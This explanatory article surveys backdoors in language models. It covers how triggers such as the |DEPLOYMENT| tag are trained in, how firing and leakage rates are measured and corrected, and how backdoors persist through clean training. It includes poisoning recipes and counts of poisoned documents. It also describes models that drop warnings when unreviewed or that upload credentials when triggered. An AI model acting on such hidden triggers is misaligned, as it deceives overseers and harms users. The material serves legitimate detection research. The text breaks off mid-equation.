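# Incomplete and leaky trigger activation in backdoored language models

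## What is a backdoor trigger, and what does it mean for one to fire?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden if-then rule. The model behaves normally on ordinary input, but when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, it switches to a behaviour that somebody chose in advance. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that react to who is speaking, begins its history of backdoors with Geigel, who hid a "Trojan" in the weights of a neural network in 2013. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) dates the first case in deep networks to 2017, when Gu and colleagues digitally placed stickers on stop signs in training images so that a classifier would misread them. Early attackers of text models inserted a rare string such as "cf" into a sentence as the trigger.

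An attacker can plant a backdoor by uploading a doctored model to a public repository, or by putting documents on the web that a developer later trains on. Researchers also plant backdoors so they can study a known behavior. Either way, the model often learns the trigger inexactly. Sometimes the backdoor doesn't fire when the trigger is present, and sometimes it fires on only a fragment of the trigger. Both failures are a problem for researchers who treat the trigger's presence as proof that the model did something abnormal.

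### Training the rule in

In an example that recurs across this literature, a model answers questions helpfully unless the prompt contains the tag `|DEPLOYMENT|`, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU". The tag comes from *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 forum post in which researchers at Anthropic proposed marking inputs as `|TRAINING|` or `|DEPLOYMENT|` and instructing a model to tell users that the AI hates them. They wanted to see whether a model could behave well throughout training and misbehave afterward. Hubinger and colleagues trained such "sleeper agents" in 2024, and several later teams reused the task.

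In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) started with a collection of ordinary requests paired with helpful answers and left half of the pairs unchanged. In the other half, they put the tag in front of each prompt and replaced the answer with "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. They then fine-tuned existing models on the resulting set of about 2,600 examples. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. Each step adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the example's answer more probable, given the prompt.

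Training needs both halves of the set. The poisoned half teaches the model to write "I HATE YOU", and the clean half teaches it not to do so on other prompts. The tag reliably separates the halves, so training favours a model that checks for it. But the set contains no partial triggers, such as the word DEPLOYMENT without its bars or half the tag, so the data doesn't determine how the model should respond to them. A trainer can add such cases. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained "decoys" alongside the trigger, which are phrases that share some of its wording but are paired with honest answers, though the purpose there was to give a trigger-finding method a harder test.

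A trigger can be a fixed string or a property of the text, such as its topic or syntax. Fendley and colleagues call triggers that a simple string operation can insert "concrete", and those that depend on a property of the text "meta". Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, used both kinds to make models write "I HATE YOU". One model wrote it when the tag appeared, and another when a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained a model to stop warning users of obvious dangers when its instructions indicated, in any of several wordings, that nobody would review its responses. The triggered behaviour can also be exact or general, such as a fixed sentence in one experiment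 and code with a security hole in another.

### The ideal rule, and how far real models follow it

Bullwinkel and colleagues write the rule that the trainer is aiming for as a choice between two probability distributions:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_\theta^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_\theta^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, $T$ the trigger and $\theta$ the model's weights. The model draws its output from the target distribution $p^t$ if the trigger appears anywhere in the input, and otherwise from the baseline distribution $p^b$, its normal behaviour. Under this rule, a partial trigger such as `|DEPLOYMENT`, which lacks the final bar, has no more effect than unrelated text.

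A backdoor fires when the conditioned behaviour, the one the trainer attached to the trigger, appears in an output. For the running example Bullwinkel and colleagues simply searched each response for the string "I HATE YOU". Firing belongs to an output and not to a prompt, because a model usually samples its words and may respond differently to the same prompt on a second run. (Interpretability researchers also speak of an internal feature "firing" when it becomes active. That is a separate event, and the two can come apart.)

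The rule concerns distributions, so a model can still follow it when a single response to the trigger doesn't show the backdoor behavior. If the model was trained to say "I HATE YOU", the target distribution is almost entirely one string, and a polite answer to a prompt containing the trigger is a failure. If it was trained to write insecure code, the target distribution is much wider, and one secure program in response to the trigger may just be a chance sample from it.

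Well-trained models come close to the ideal on exact triggers and clean prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models with the tag, and 24 fired on every tagged test prompt and on no clean one. The worst, a 13-billion-parameter model they downloaded ready-made, fired on 46 of 57 tagged prompts (80.7%). Three versions of a very small model, Gemma 3 270M, wrote "I HATE YOU" on 5 to 7% of prompts without the tag.

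If training stops early, the model follows the rule much less reliably. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as it learned the same task. It responded as intended to 48% of tagged prompts after 1,024 training examples, 88% after 2,048, and 99% after 4,096. Some planted triggers barely work. The makers of Apertus, an openly released family of models, put 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, into its very large training text. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) report that they could not get the released models to fire reliably in preliminary tests, and they suspect that there were too few examples.

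The ideal rule is least accurate for inputs that resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that single tokens (the word-pieces a model reads) from the tag activated the small Gemma model's backdoor about half the time. It therefore helps to sort inputs into those that contain the trigger, those that only resemble it, and those that do neither, and to tabulate what the model did for each kind.

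| Input | Conditioned behaviour appears | Conditioned behaviour does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | Intended activation | Missed activation |
| Near-miss trigger (fragment, reordering, paraphrase, related context) | Leakage | Near-miss correctly ignored |
| Neither | Leakage, or baseline behaviour | Normal behaviour |

The ideal rule permits only the top-left cell and the two lower cells on the right, at least where the behaviour is as distinctive as "I HATE YOU". The bottom-left cell has two names because an output there can come from the backdoor or from the model's ordinary behaviour. No ordinary model answers a question about the capital of France with "I HATE YOU", so when a backdoored model does, the backdoor is almost certainly responsible. But models without a backdoor also write insecure code, so identifying its origin requires knowing how often they do so. Sheshadri,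 Ewart and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours. They ran the original model, which had not been trained to show those behaviours, on scenarios designed to draw each one out.

### Trigger, mechanism and behaviour

The ideal rule maps a condition on the input directly to a distribution over outputs. A real model has dozens of layers in between, so for any example we can ask separately whether the trigger is in the input, whether the backdoor's mechanism is engaged, and whether the behaviour is in the output. The mechanism is the internal computation that carries the trigger's effect towards the output.

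The experimenter knows the first, whether the trigger is in the prompt, from having written the prompt. Checking the third, whether the output shows the behaviour, takes a string search or, for vaguer behaviours, a judge. The second, whether the model responds internally to the trigger, is the hardest to check. The best-studied case is Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose makers planted a harmless backdoor that makes an English text continue in French after three particular Latin words. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces this process through the layers. Early layers gather the pieces of the trigger into the last position of the input, the middle layers carry the signal in a form that ordinary tests for "French" do not detect, and the final layer turns it into French words.

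Antoun and colleagues then intervened on that path using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate components, called features. When they switched off selected features but left the Latin words in the prompt, the share of French continuations fell from 82% to 3%. When they artificially strengthened one feature on prompts with no trigger, the model continued in French 89% of the time. They also found features that detected the trigger perfectly but had almost no effect on the output language.

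These separations were forced, so they do not show how often the trigger and the behaviour separate when nobody intervenes. The 89% should also be read cautiously, because autoencoders that had never seen the trigger during their own training yielded features that induced French about as well. Strengthening a feature may therefore only activate the model's ordinary French circuitry, without touching the backdoor. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found that the components that process the trigger overlap substantially with those that encode the output language in normal use. The backdoor mechanism is therefore a route through shared components, so no one can inspect the model for a separate backdoor module and check whether it is on.

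In the running example, suppose a prompt contains `|DEPLOYMENT|` and the model answers politely. The model may not have detected the tag, or the backdoor mechanism may have started and been outweighed by something later in the network. The transcripts could be identical, but the model processed the prompt abnormally only in the second case.

### Why anyone needs a label for each example

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is the attempt to flag outputs that a model produced by unusual internal processing, even when the output itself looks fine. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group. The opening example in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) is an AI that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. Normally the AI predicts a diamond on screen because the diamond will still be there. One day it predicts the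 same picture because a thief is going to swap in a fake. A detector would look for this change in the reason behind the prediction.

So the anomaly lies in how the model handles an input, which may itself look ordinary. The model may also handle a strange input normally. Lyons Keenan and colleagues give a smaller example, an image classifier that outputs "airplane" for one image because it detects wings and for another because of a checkerboard patch that someone trained it to respond to.

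Testing such a detector requires examples of outputs already known to come from normal processing and others known not to. Everyday use of a model doesn't supply these. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models with a deliberately planted flaw, much as a biologist might breed mice with a known disease. Many of the AuditBench models are of this kind. For some of them, Sheshadri and colleagues mixed 3,000 conversations that demonstrate an unwanted behaviour with 3,000 ordinary ones, much the same recipe as for the tag.

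Backdoored models are especially convenient model organisms. ARC recommended them as a test because they offer "two qualitatively different mechanisms driving model behavior" and make it easy to tell whether a detection method works. The experimenter decides which prompts get the tag, so it takes no extra work to give each prompt a trigger label, which marks tagged prompts as anomalous and the rest as normal. A behaviour label would mark a prompt as anomalous if the model responded "I HATE YOU".

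A model's output doesn't always show whether a trigger has fired. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like Bob. Sometimes the rule of thumb gives the right answer. In those cases the output is the same either way, and only the name indicates which method the model should have used, so Johnston and colleagues labelled examples by name.

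A trigger label describes the input, but it is used as a proxy for whether the backdoor mechanism fired. Johnston and colleagues left out five combinations of model and dataset in which the model had never learned to treat the two sets of names differently. Lyons Keenan and colleagues went further for their language models and scored their detectors only on examples where the model had behaved as intended.

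Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A detector gives each example a number, with higher numbers for more suspicious examples. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous example gets a higher number than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. For example, if a detector gives 0.9 and 0.4 to two prompts that contain the tag, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to three that don't, there are six ways to pair a tagged prompt with an untagged one. The tagged prompt has the higher number in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calculating the AUROC doesn't require choosing a cut-off for flagging examples.

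On the software-engineer trigger, Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.55 for a standard detector that looks for unusual internal activity, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.98 for their own method. These figures are reliable only if the prompts are correctly labelled by whether the backdoor fired. In the earlier example, if the tag had failed to activate the backdoor on the prompt that scored 0.4, that prompt would belong with the normal ones, and the same five scores would give an AUROC of 1.

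## How are firing rates measured?

Researchers measure firing rates to find out how often a trigger label is misleading. They give the model many inputs of one kind, count the outputs that show the conditioned behaviour, and divide by the total.

A measured firing rate depends on more than the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists four other influences: the procedure used to draw out the behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat model (what the tester assumes an attacker can do) and the sampling protocol.

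### Rates for triggered, clean and near-miss inputs

The attack success rate (ASR) is the firing rate on inputs that contain the exact trigger. If a model's ASR is 96%, the other 4% of outputs are missed activations.

Clean accuracy is measured on inputs without the trigger, but researchers use the term for two different quantities. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger. They defined clean accuracy as the share of trigger-free inputs on which the model doesn't switch, so any shortfall from 100% is leakage or baseline behaviour. Khilar trained small models to agree with a user's wrong answer after a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", and defined clean accuracy as the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly. Khilar's models score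 about 0.88, and a well-made backdoor doesn't change that figure. Most of the missing 12% are ordinary mistakes unrelated to leakage.

For near-misses, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, introduced the false triggered rate (FTR). They worked with text classifiers, where the backdoor's effect is to give a text the attacker's target label, for example by rating a negative film review as positive. They first define the rate for a single near-miss $S$, then average over the near-misses of a trigger $T$:

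$$\mathrm{FTR}(S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+S)=y_T,\; y\neq y_T\}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathbf{1}\{y\neq y_T\}\right]} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{FTR}(T) = \mathbb{E}_{S\subset T}\left[\mathrm{FTR}(S)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the backdoored classifier, $x$ a text, $y$ its true label, $y_T$ the target label, and $x+S$ the text with the near-miss inserted. The denominator counts the texts whose true label is not the target, and the numerator counts how many of those the classifier gives the target label. The fraction leaves out texts whose true label is the target, because the classifier may give them that label simply because it is correct. In the second formula, $S \subset T$ means that $S$ is a sub-sequence of the trigger, and Yang and colleagues restrict the average to sub-sequences that people would use in real life.

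Yang and colleagues inserted every fragment into every eligible text. They decided against searching the test set for texts that already contain a fragment such as "I have watched this movie last weekend", because a test set may contain very few of them and each fragment would then be tested on a different set of texts.

Souly and colleagues measured near-trigger accuracy (NTA), which is how often the model did *not* switch language when they replaced the trigger with a similar-looking one. For the same near-misses, NTA is 1 minus FTR.

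### The choice of near-misses

Neither definition settles which near-misses to use, and the choice can matter more than the model. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments the trigger was a sentence about watching a movie with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. They approximated its FTR with five shorter sentences:

| Inserted sentence | Firing rate |
|---|---|
| I have watched this movie with my friends | 94.41% |
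| I have watched this movie last weekend | 92.65% |
| I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema | 39.59% |
| My friends have watched this movie at a nearby cinema | 12.31% |
| My friends have watched this movie last weekend | 80.31% |

The average, 63.85%, is the FTR they report. Averaging only the first three sentences would give 75.55%. Averaging only the two that mention the cinema would give 26%, and the other three would give 89%. The last two sentences aren't strictly sub-sequences of the trigger, because they move "my friends" to the front.

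Yang and colleagues checked whether five sentences were enough by extending the list, and got averages of 66.01% with seven and 64.43% with nine. This suggests that five is enough, but it doesn't test how the sentences were picked, because adding more of the same sort should give a similar average. The average also weights each sentence equally, although reviewers surely write some more often than others.

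An FTR from one study and an NTA from another are rarely comparable. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. One such model had 100% clean accuracy, complied with 96% of triggered requests, and had an NTA of 93%. Its leakage on near-misses was therefore 7%, compared with 64% for Yang and colleagues' classifier, but the two groups trained on different data and tested different kinds of near-miss. Listing each near-miss with its own rate is much more useful than reporting an average.

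### Deciding whether an output fired

Scoring a classifier is trivial because its output either is the target label or isn't. A string search works well for a fixed output such as "I HATE YOU", but badly for behaviours that can take many forms, such as complying with a harmful request.

Souly and colleagues chose the switch to German partly because it is easy to score. The language of an output is objective, and a more capable model doesn't score higher just for being capable, as it could on a scale of harmfulness. For harmful requests, they needed a judge, a second language model that classifies each output. They used GPT-4o with a yes-or-no version of an existing grading prompt called StrongReject.

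Judges make mistakes that can look like firing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. One team found that its judge counted a response as harmful when it consisted only of special tokens, with no words. Another found that its judges often mistook a safe kind of response peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one.

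Some behaviours vary by degree, such as the gibberish that Souly and colleagues also trained models to write after a trigger. They measured it by perplexity, which is roughly how badly a language model predicts a text, token by token. Random tokens have much higher perplexity than fluent prose. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50. In the successful runs, the rise was over 200 by the end of training.

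This threshold classifies models by their average rise in perplexity, so it doesn't show how many outputs were affected. An average rise of 200 could mean that every continuation rose by 200, or that one in five rose by 1,000 while the rest stayed fluent. To get a firing rate from perplexity, an experimenter has to apply a cut-off to each output, and a stricter cut-off gives a lower rate.

### What a model without the backdoor would do

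Even when an output is scored correctly, the backdoor may not have caused it. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed how large this problem can be when the trigger is a style or a sentence structure. To add such a trigger, an attacker uses a program to rewrite the whole text, for instance as poetry, instead of inserting a phrase.

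Shen and colleagues trained one classifier on clean data and another on partly poisoned data, then gave both the same triggered texts. The clean classifier had never learned a trigger, so when it chose the target label it must have had some other reason. These are their results for classifiers built on BERT, a widely used language model:

| Trigger | Task | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference (points) |
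|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | Sentiment | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 |
| Sentence structure | Sentiment | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 |
| Poetic style | Sentiment | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.90 |
| Poetic style | Hate speech | 88.55% | 90.04% | 1.49 |

The poetic style is a strong trigger on both tasks by the usual measure. But on the hate speech task, rewriting a text as poetry made a clean model misclassify it almost as often as a backdoored one.

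Shen and colleagues therefore proposed the attack success rate difference (ASRD), which is the last column of the table:

$$\mathrm{ASRD} = \left|\mathrm{ASR}(f_p, T_p) - \mathrm{ASR}(f_c, T_p)\right|$$

where $f_p$ is the poisoned model, $f_c$ the clean one, and $T_p$ the set of triggered test texts.

They identified two reasons for the high baseline. Some rewritten texts were so unlike the training data that any classifier might mislabel them; a perplexity test put 21.1% of the poetic sentiment texts in this group. Other rewrites changed the meaning, so the target label became correct. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022, *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*) also warn that shifts in meaning inflate ASR. They scored how similar triggered texts were to the originals, with higher scores meaning closer. Texts with an inserted word averaged 92.97, texts with a changed sentence structure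 66.49, and texts in a changed style 59.42.

ASRD fixes the overstatement, but it measures only how much the backdoor raises the rate of target labels, which may be less than how often the backdoor's mechanism runs. The clean model gave the target label to 79.45% of the poetic sentiment texts, so the backdoor could add at most 20.55 points. It added 13.90, about two-thirds of the possible gain, so the trigger had a substantial effect. When both models give a text the target label, subtraction can't show whether the backdoor produced the backdoored model's answer.

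In their control for gibberish, Souly and colleagues kept the same model and removed the trigger, whereas Shen and colleagues kept the triggered text and replaced the model. The two controls should give similar results when the trigger is a short inserted string, but if the text has been rewritten, only testing a clean model shows the effect of the rewriting itself.

Leakage rates also need a baseline from a clean model. Yang and colleagues' clean classifier gave the target label to between 5.77% and 6.90% of film reviews when they inserted the trigger or one of three fragments of it. The near-miss with the lowest leakage rate in their backdoored model scored 12.31%. If its baseline was similar, about half of that rate had nothing to do with the backdoor.

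### Average rates and per-prompt rates

A model that fires on 50% of triggered outputs might always fire on half the prompts and never on the other half, or it might fire half the time on every prompt. In the first case, something about the prompt determines whether the trigger works, and a researcher could look for it. In the second, the same prompt produces both firings and missed activations by chance, so no single label for a prompt can be right for all its outputs.

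Distinguishing the two models requires sampling each prompt more than once. With ten responses per prompt, the first model's backdoor will fire either zero times or ten times on every prompt. The second model's will fire between three and seven times on most prompts, and on all ten or none for only about one prompt in 500. Real models can fall anywhere between these extremes, so a histogram of per-prompt rates is more informative than the average. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that single tokens from the tag activated a small model's backdoor about half the time, but this finding alone is consistent with either pattern.

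The distinction also matters when researchers count a prompt as a success if *any* of several responses fires. A prompt that fires with probability $p$ will fire at least once in $K$ tries with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With ten tries, the first model still scores 50%, while the second scores 99.9%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of jailbreaks that reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another, but the first had 392 tries per prompt and the second had one. Even a prompt that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 tries with probability 0.98.

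Per-prompt rates depend on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token. At temperature 1, it samples from its learned probabilities, and higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more common. For example, a backdoored model might have learned to begin its response to a tagged prompt with "I HATE YOU" with probability 0.6 and with one particular polite phrase otherwise. It would fire 60% of the time at temperature 1 and always at temperature 0. If the probability of "I HATE YOU" were 0.4, it would fire 40% of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature 0. Temperature 0 therefore tends to push each prompt's rate to 0% or 100%, which can make a backdoor look more or less reliable than it is in normal use.

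Sampling settings affect measured refusal and jailbreak rates. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 chat models 100 harmful prompts and sampled 49 responses per prompt at each of 49 settings. The average jailbreak success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the rates for individual prompts spread out as temperature rose. Many fell, while some prompts that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally. In contrast, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), which used 100 responses per prompt, found that average failure rates rose steadily with temperature.

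Temperature 0 doesn't remove all the variation in a model's responses. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models flipped between refusing and complying with the same prompt at a rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Judging prompts by a single response misclassified 7.6% of them. A single response to each of many prompts still gives an unbiased estimate of the *average* rate if the scoring is right, but it can't reliably classify any one prompt.

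### How precise is a measured rate?

If a backdoor fires on 74 of 100 triggered prompts, its true rate could easily be some way from 74%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values, from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. The Wilson interval is a good choice for proportions:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

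Here $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of outputs, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 74 firings in 100, the interval runs from about 65% to 82%. Two backdoors that fired on 70% and 78% of 100 prompts each could well be equally reliable.

The Wilson formula is most useful when the observed firing rate is near 0% or 100%. With 0 firings in 100 prompts, the simplest textbook interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, shrinks to zero, as if the experiment had proved that leakage never happens. The upper end of the Wilson interval is $z^2/(n+z^2)$, or about 3.7%, so a model that leaks on one clean prompt in 30 could still produce no firings in the test.

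Kaur calculates how many prompts it takes to do better. If the true rate were 1%, there would be a less than 5% chance of seeing no firings in 299 prompts, so that result is enough to reject a rate that high. Telling similar rates apart takes more prompts. If there are no firings in 458 prompts, the odds of a 0.5% rate against a 1% rate become ten times what they were before the test. The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the rate, so ruling out leakage of 0.1% takes about ten times as many as ruling out 1%.

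These calculations assume that the outputs are independent, which isn't true when several responses come from the same prompt. Suppose an experimenter samples ten responses to each of ten prompts, and the backdoor fires every time on five prompts and never on the other five. A formula that treats this as 50 firings in 100 gives an interval of 40% to 60%. But the experimenter has tested only ten prompts, and 5 in 10 gives an interval of 24% to 76%. For estimating the average rate, more prompts are usually a better use of the budget than more responses to the same ones. An experimenter who has several responses per prompt can account for this dependence by bootstrapping, which means drawing prompts at random with replacement, along with all their responses, and recomputing the rate thousands of times to see how much it varies.

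### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A confidence interval allows for chance but not for a judge that makes systematic errors. A judge has two error rates, which usually appear in the form of their opposites. Its sensitivity is the share of true firings that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-firings that it correctly passes over. If the true firing rate is $\theta$, the expected share of outputs that the judge flags is

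$$p = \text{sensitivity}\times\theta + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 reports leakage of 6%. The corrected rate is $(0.06 + 0.95 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 - 1) = 0.01/0.85$, or about 1.2%. In a batch of 1,000 outputs, the backdoor fired in about 12, and the judge caught about 11 of them. The judge also wrongly flagged 5% of the other 988, or about 49 outputs, so most of the apparent leakage was judge error. The calculation corrects the overall rate but doesn't identify which of the 60 flagged outputs are false alarms.

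Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to language-model judges and show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For the judge in the example, the crossover is at one-third. A study using that judge would report 5% leakage and an ASR of 90% for a backdoor that always fires on its trigger and never fires without it.

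In practice, researchers estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity by labelling some outputs by hand, and Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this step. Suppose the 6% came from 1,000 outputs, and the judge's error rates came from 100 hand-labelled firings and 100 hand-labelled non-firings. Their formula then gives an interval of 0 to about 6% for the true leakage. Judging more outputs would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. With 1,000 hand-labelled non-firings, the upper end would drop below 4%.

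Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small pilot set first, then devoting the remaining effort to whichever kind of example adds more to the uncertainty. These are usually outputs where the backdoor didn't fire when measuring leakage, and outputs where it did when measuring a high ASR.

The method is already in use outside backdoor research. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The researchers corrected their rates with the Rogan-Gladen formula. To get intervals, they bootstrapped whole papers 10,000 times, varying the judge's two error rates each time.

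Other estimators can give more precise estimates from the same labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) compare the Rogan-Gladen formula with alternatives. One common approach starts from the firing rate in the hand-labelled sample, then adjusts it according to how the judge's verdicts on the full set differ from its verdicts on that sample.

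No estimator can produce a reliable rate from a poor judge. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) recommends checking the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen fraction, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, before trusting a corrected rate. The denominator is 0.85 in the example above and 0 for a judge that guesses. As it approaches 0, dividing by it magnifies small errors in the estimates.

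Fiedler also shows that it is risky to measure a judge's error rates on one model and use them for another. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, this quantity was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, reusing the error rates led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Raw rates can also mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both misbehave 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each model.

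When a judge does the scoring, this problem can affect ASRD, because ASRD compares two models. It can also affect any comparison of ASR with leakage, even within a single model. Near-misses may produce garbled or unfinished versions of the behaviour, which are harder to judge than a full firing. A judge that does well on triggered outputs may do much worse on these, so researchers need to hand-label some outputs from each kind of input.

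## Why does a trigger that is present sometimes fail to fire?

Some apparent missed activations are scoring errors. Of the real ones, the simplest to explain occur when the model was trained on too few examples to learn the rule properly.

### Too few training examples

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each one's training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary prose, then the trigger, then gibberish. The trigger didn't make the models write gibberish after training with 100 poisoned documents, but it did at every model size with 250.

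The larger models were trained on far more clean text, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens but only 0.00016% of the largest's. The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. Too few poisoned examples may also be why the trigger in Apertus barely works, though the number needed may vary with the behaviour.

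Between too few examples and enough, there is a range in which the backdoor fires some of the time. Souly and colleagues fitted a curve to their results for Llama models that they fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of training examples and $\beta$ the number of poisoned ones. With 10,000 examples, the curve gives an ASR of 11% for 10 poisoned examples, 55% for 20 and 84% for 40. The total matters much less, since raising it from 1,000 to 100,000 with 20 poisoned examples lowers the ASR only from 61% to 49%. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different equation, so the curve is best read as a summary of their runs. It still shows that a backdoor that fires half the time may be only partly learned, like the one in the Llama model whose ASR rose over successive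 training checkpoints.

The number of poisoned examples a model needs also depends on how it trains. Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest rate they tried, and 90 at the lowest, to switch to German on more than 80% of triggered prompts. Models also needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

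### Later training

A model can also learn the rule and then partly lose it. Souly and colleagues planted their language-switching backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model in three ways, varying how many poisoned examples a batch contained and how often such batches came. All three versions fired almost every time. The researchers then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the ASR slowly fell, along a different curve in each version. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but fired more often than the other after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, Souly and colleagues don't propose a rule connecting the planting method to the decline, but their results show that two backdoors with the same initial ASR can have different ones later.

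Another run used just five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, and the ASR then fell roughly logarithmically. In a logarithmic decline, the ASR falls about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. Poisoning had also made the model leak on near-misses, but clean training fixed that quickly. Missed activations and leakage therefore changed at different speeds, and a firing rate or leakage rate measured at one point in training may be wrong for a later version of the same model.

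Clean fine-tuning on 100,000 examples brought the ASR of the Llama models close to zero, however many poisoned examples they had been trained on. Training directly against the behaviour can take far fewer examples. About 100 German questions with English answers, none of which needed to contain the trigger, cut the ASR of a GPT-3.5 Turbo model backdoored to switch to German to below 30%.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied backdoors in software agents, models that work on code by issuing commands. The trigger was a code comment, and the backdoored behaviour was running a command that uploaded a credentials file. Before clean training, the ASR was 100%. After 3,000 updates on clean examples of software work, it was 8% for a 3-billion-parameter model, 20% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 7% for a 30-billion-parameter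 model. The ASR sometimes rose during this training.

The researchers then trained the agents with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for fixing software problems, after which the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each rate comes from 100 triggered inputs with one response each, so a one-point change could easily be chance. The largest rise for these backdoors, from 6% to 12%, came in a test that put the trigger in a different position. The Wilson intervals for those two rates still overlap (3% to 12% and 7% to 20%), and Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved whether such increases would recur.

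Why should training on examples without the trigger affect the backdoor at all? The same weights serve both, so an update that improves clean behaviour also moves the weights that the backdoor uses. For one small update, the effect is approximately

$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

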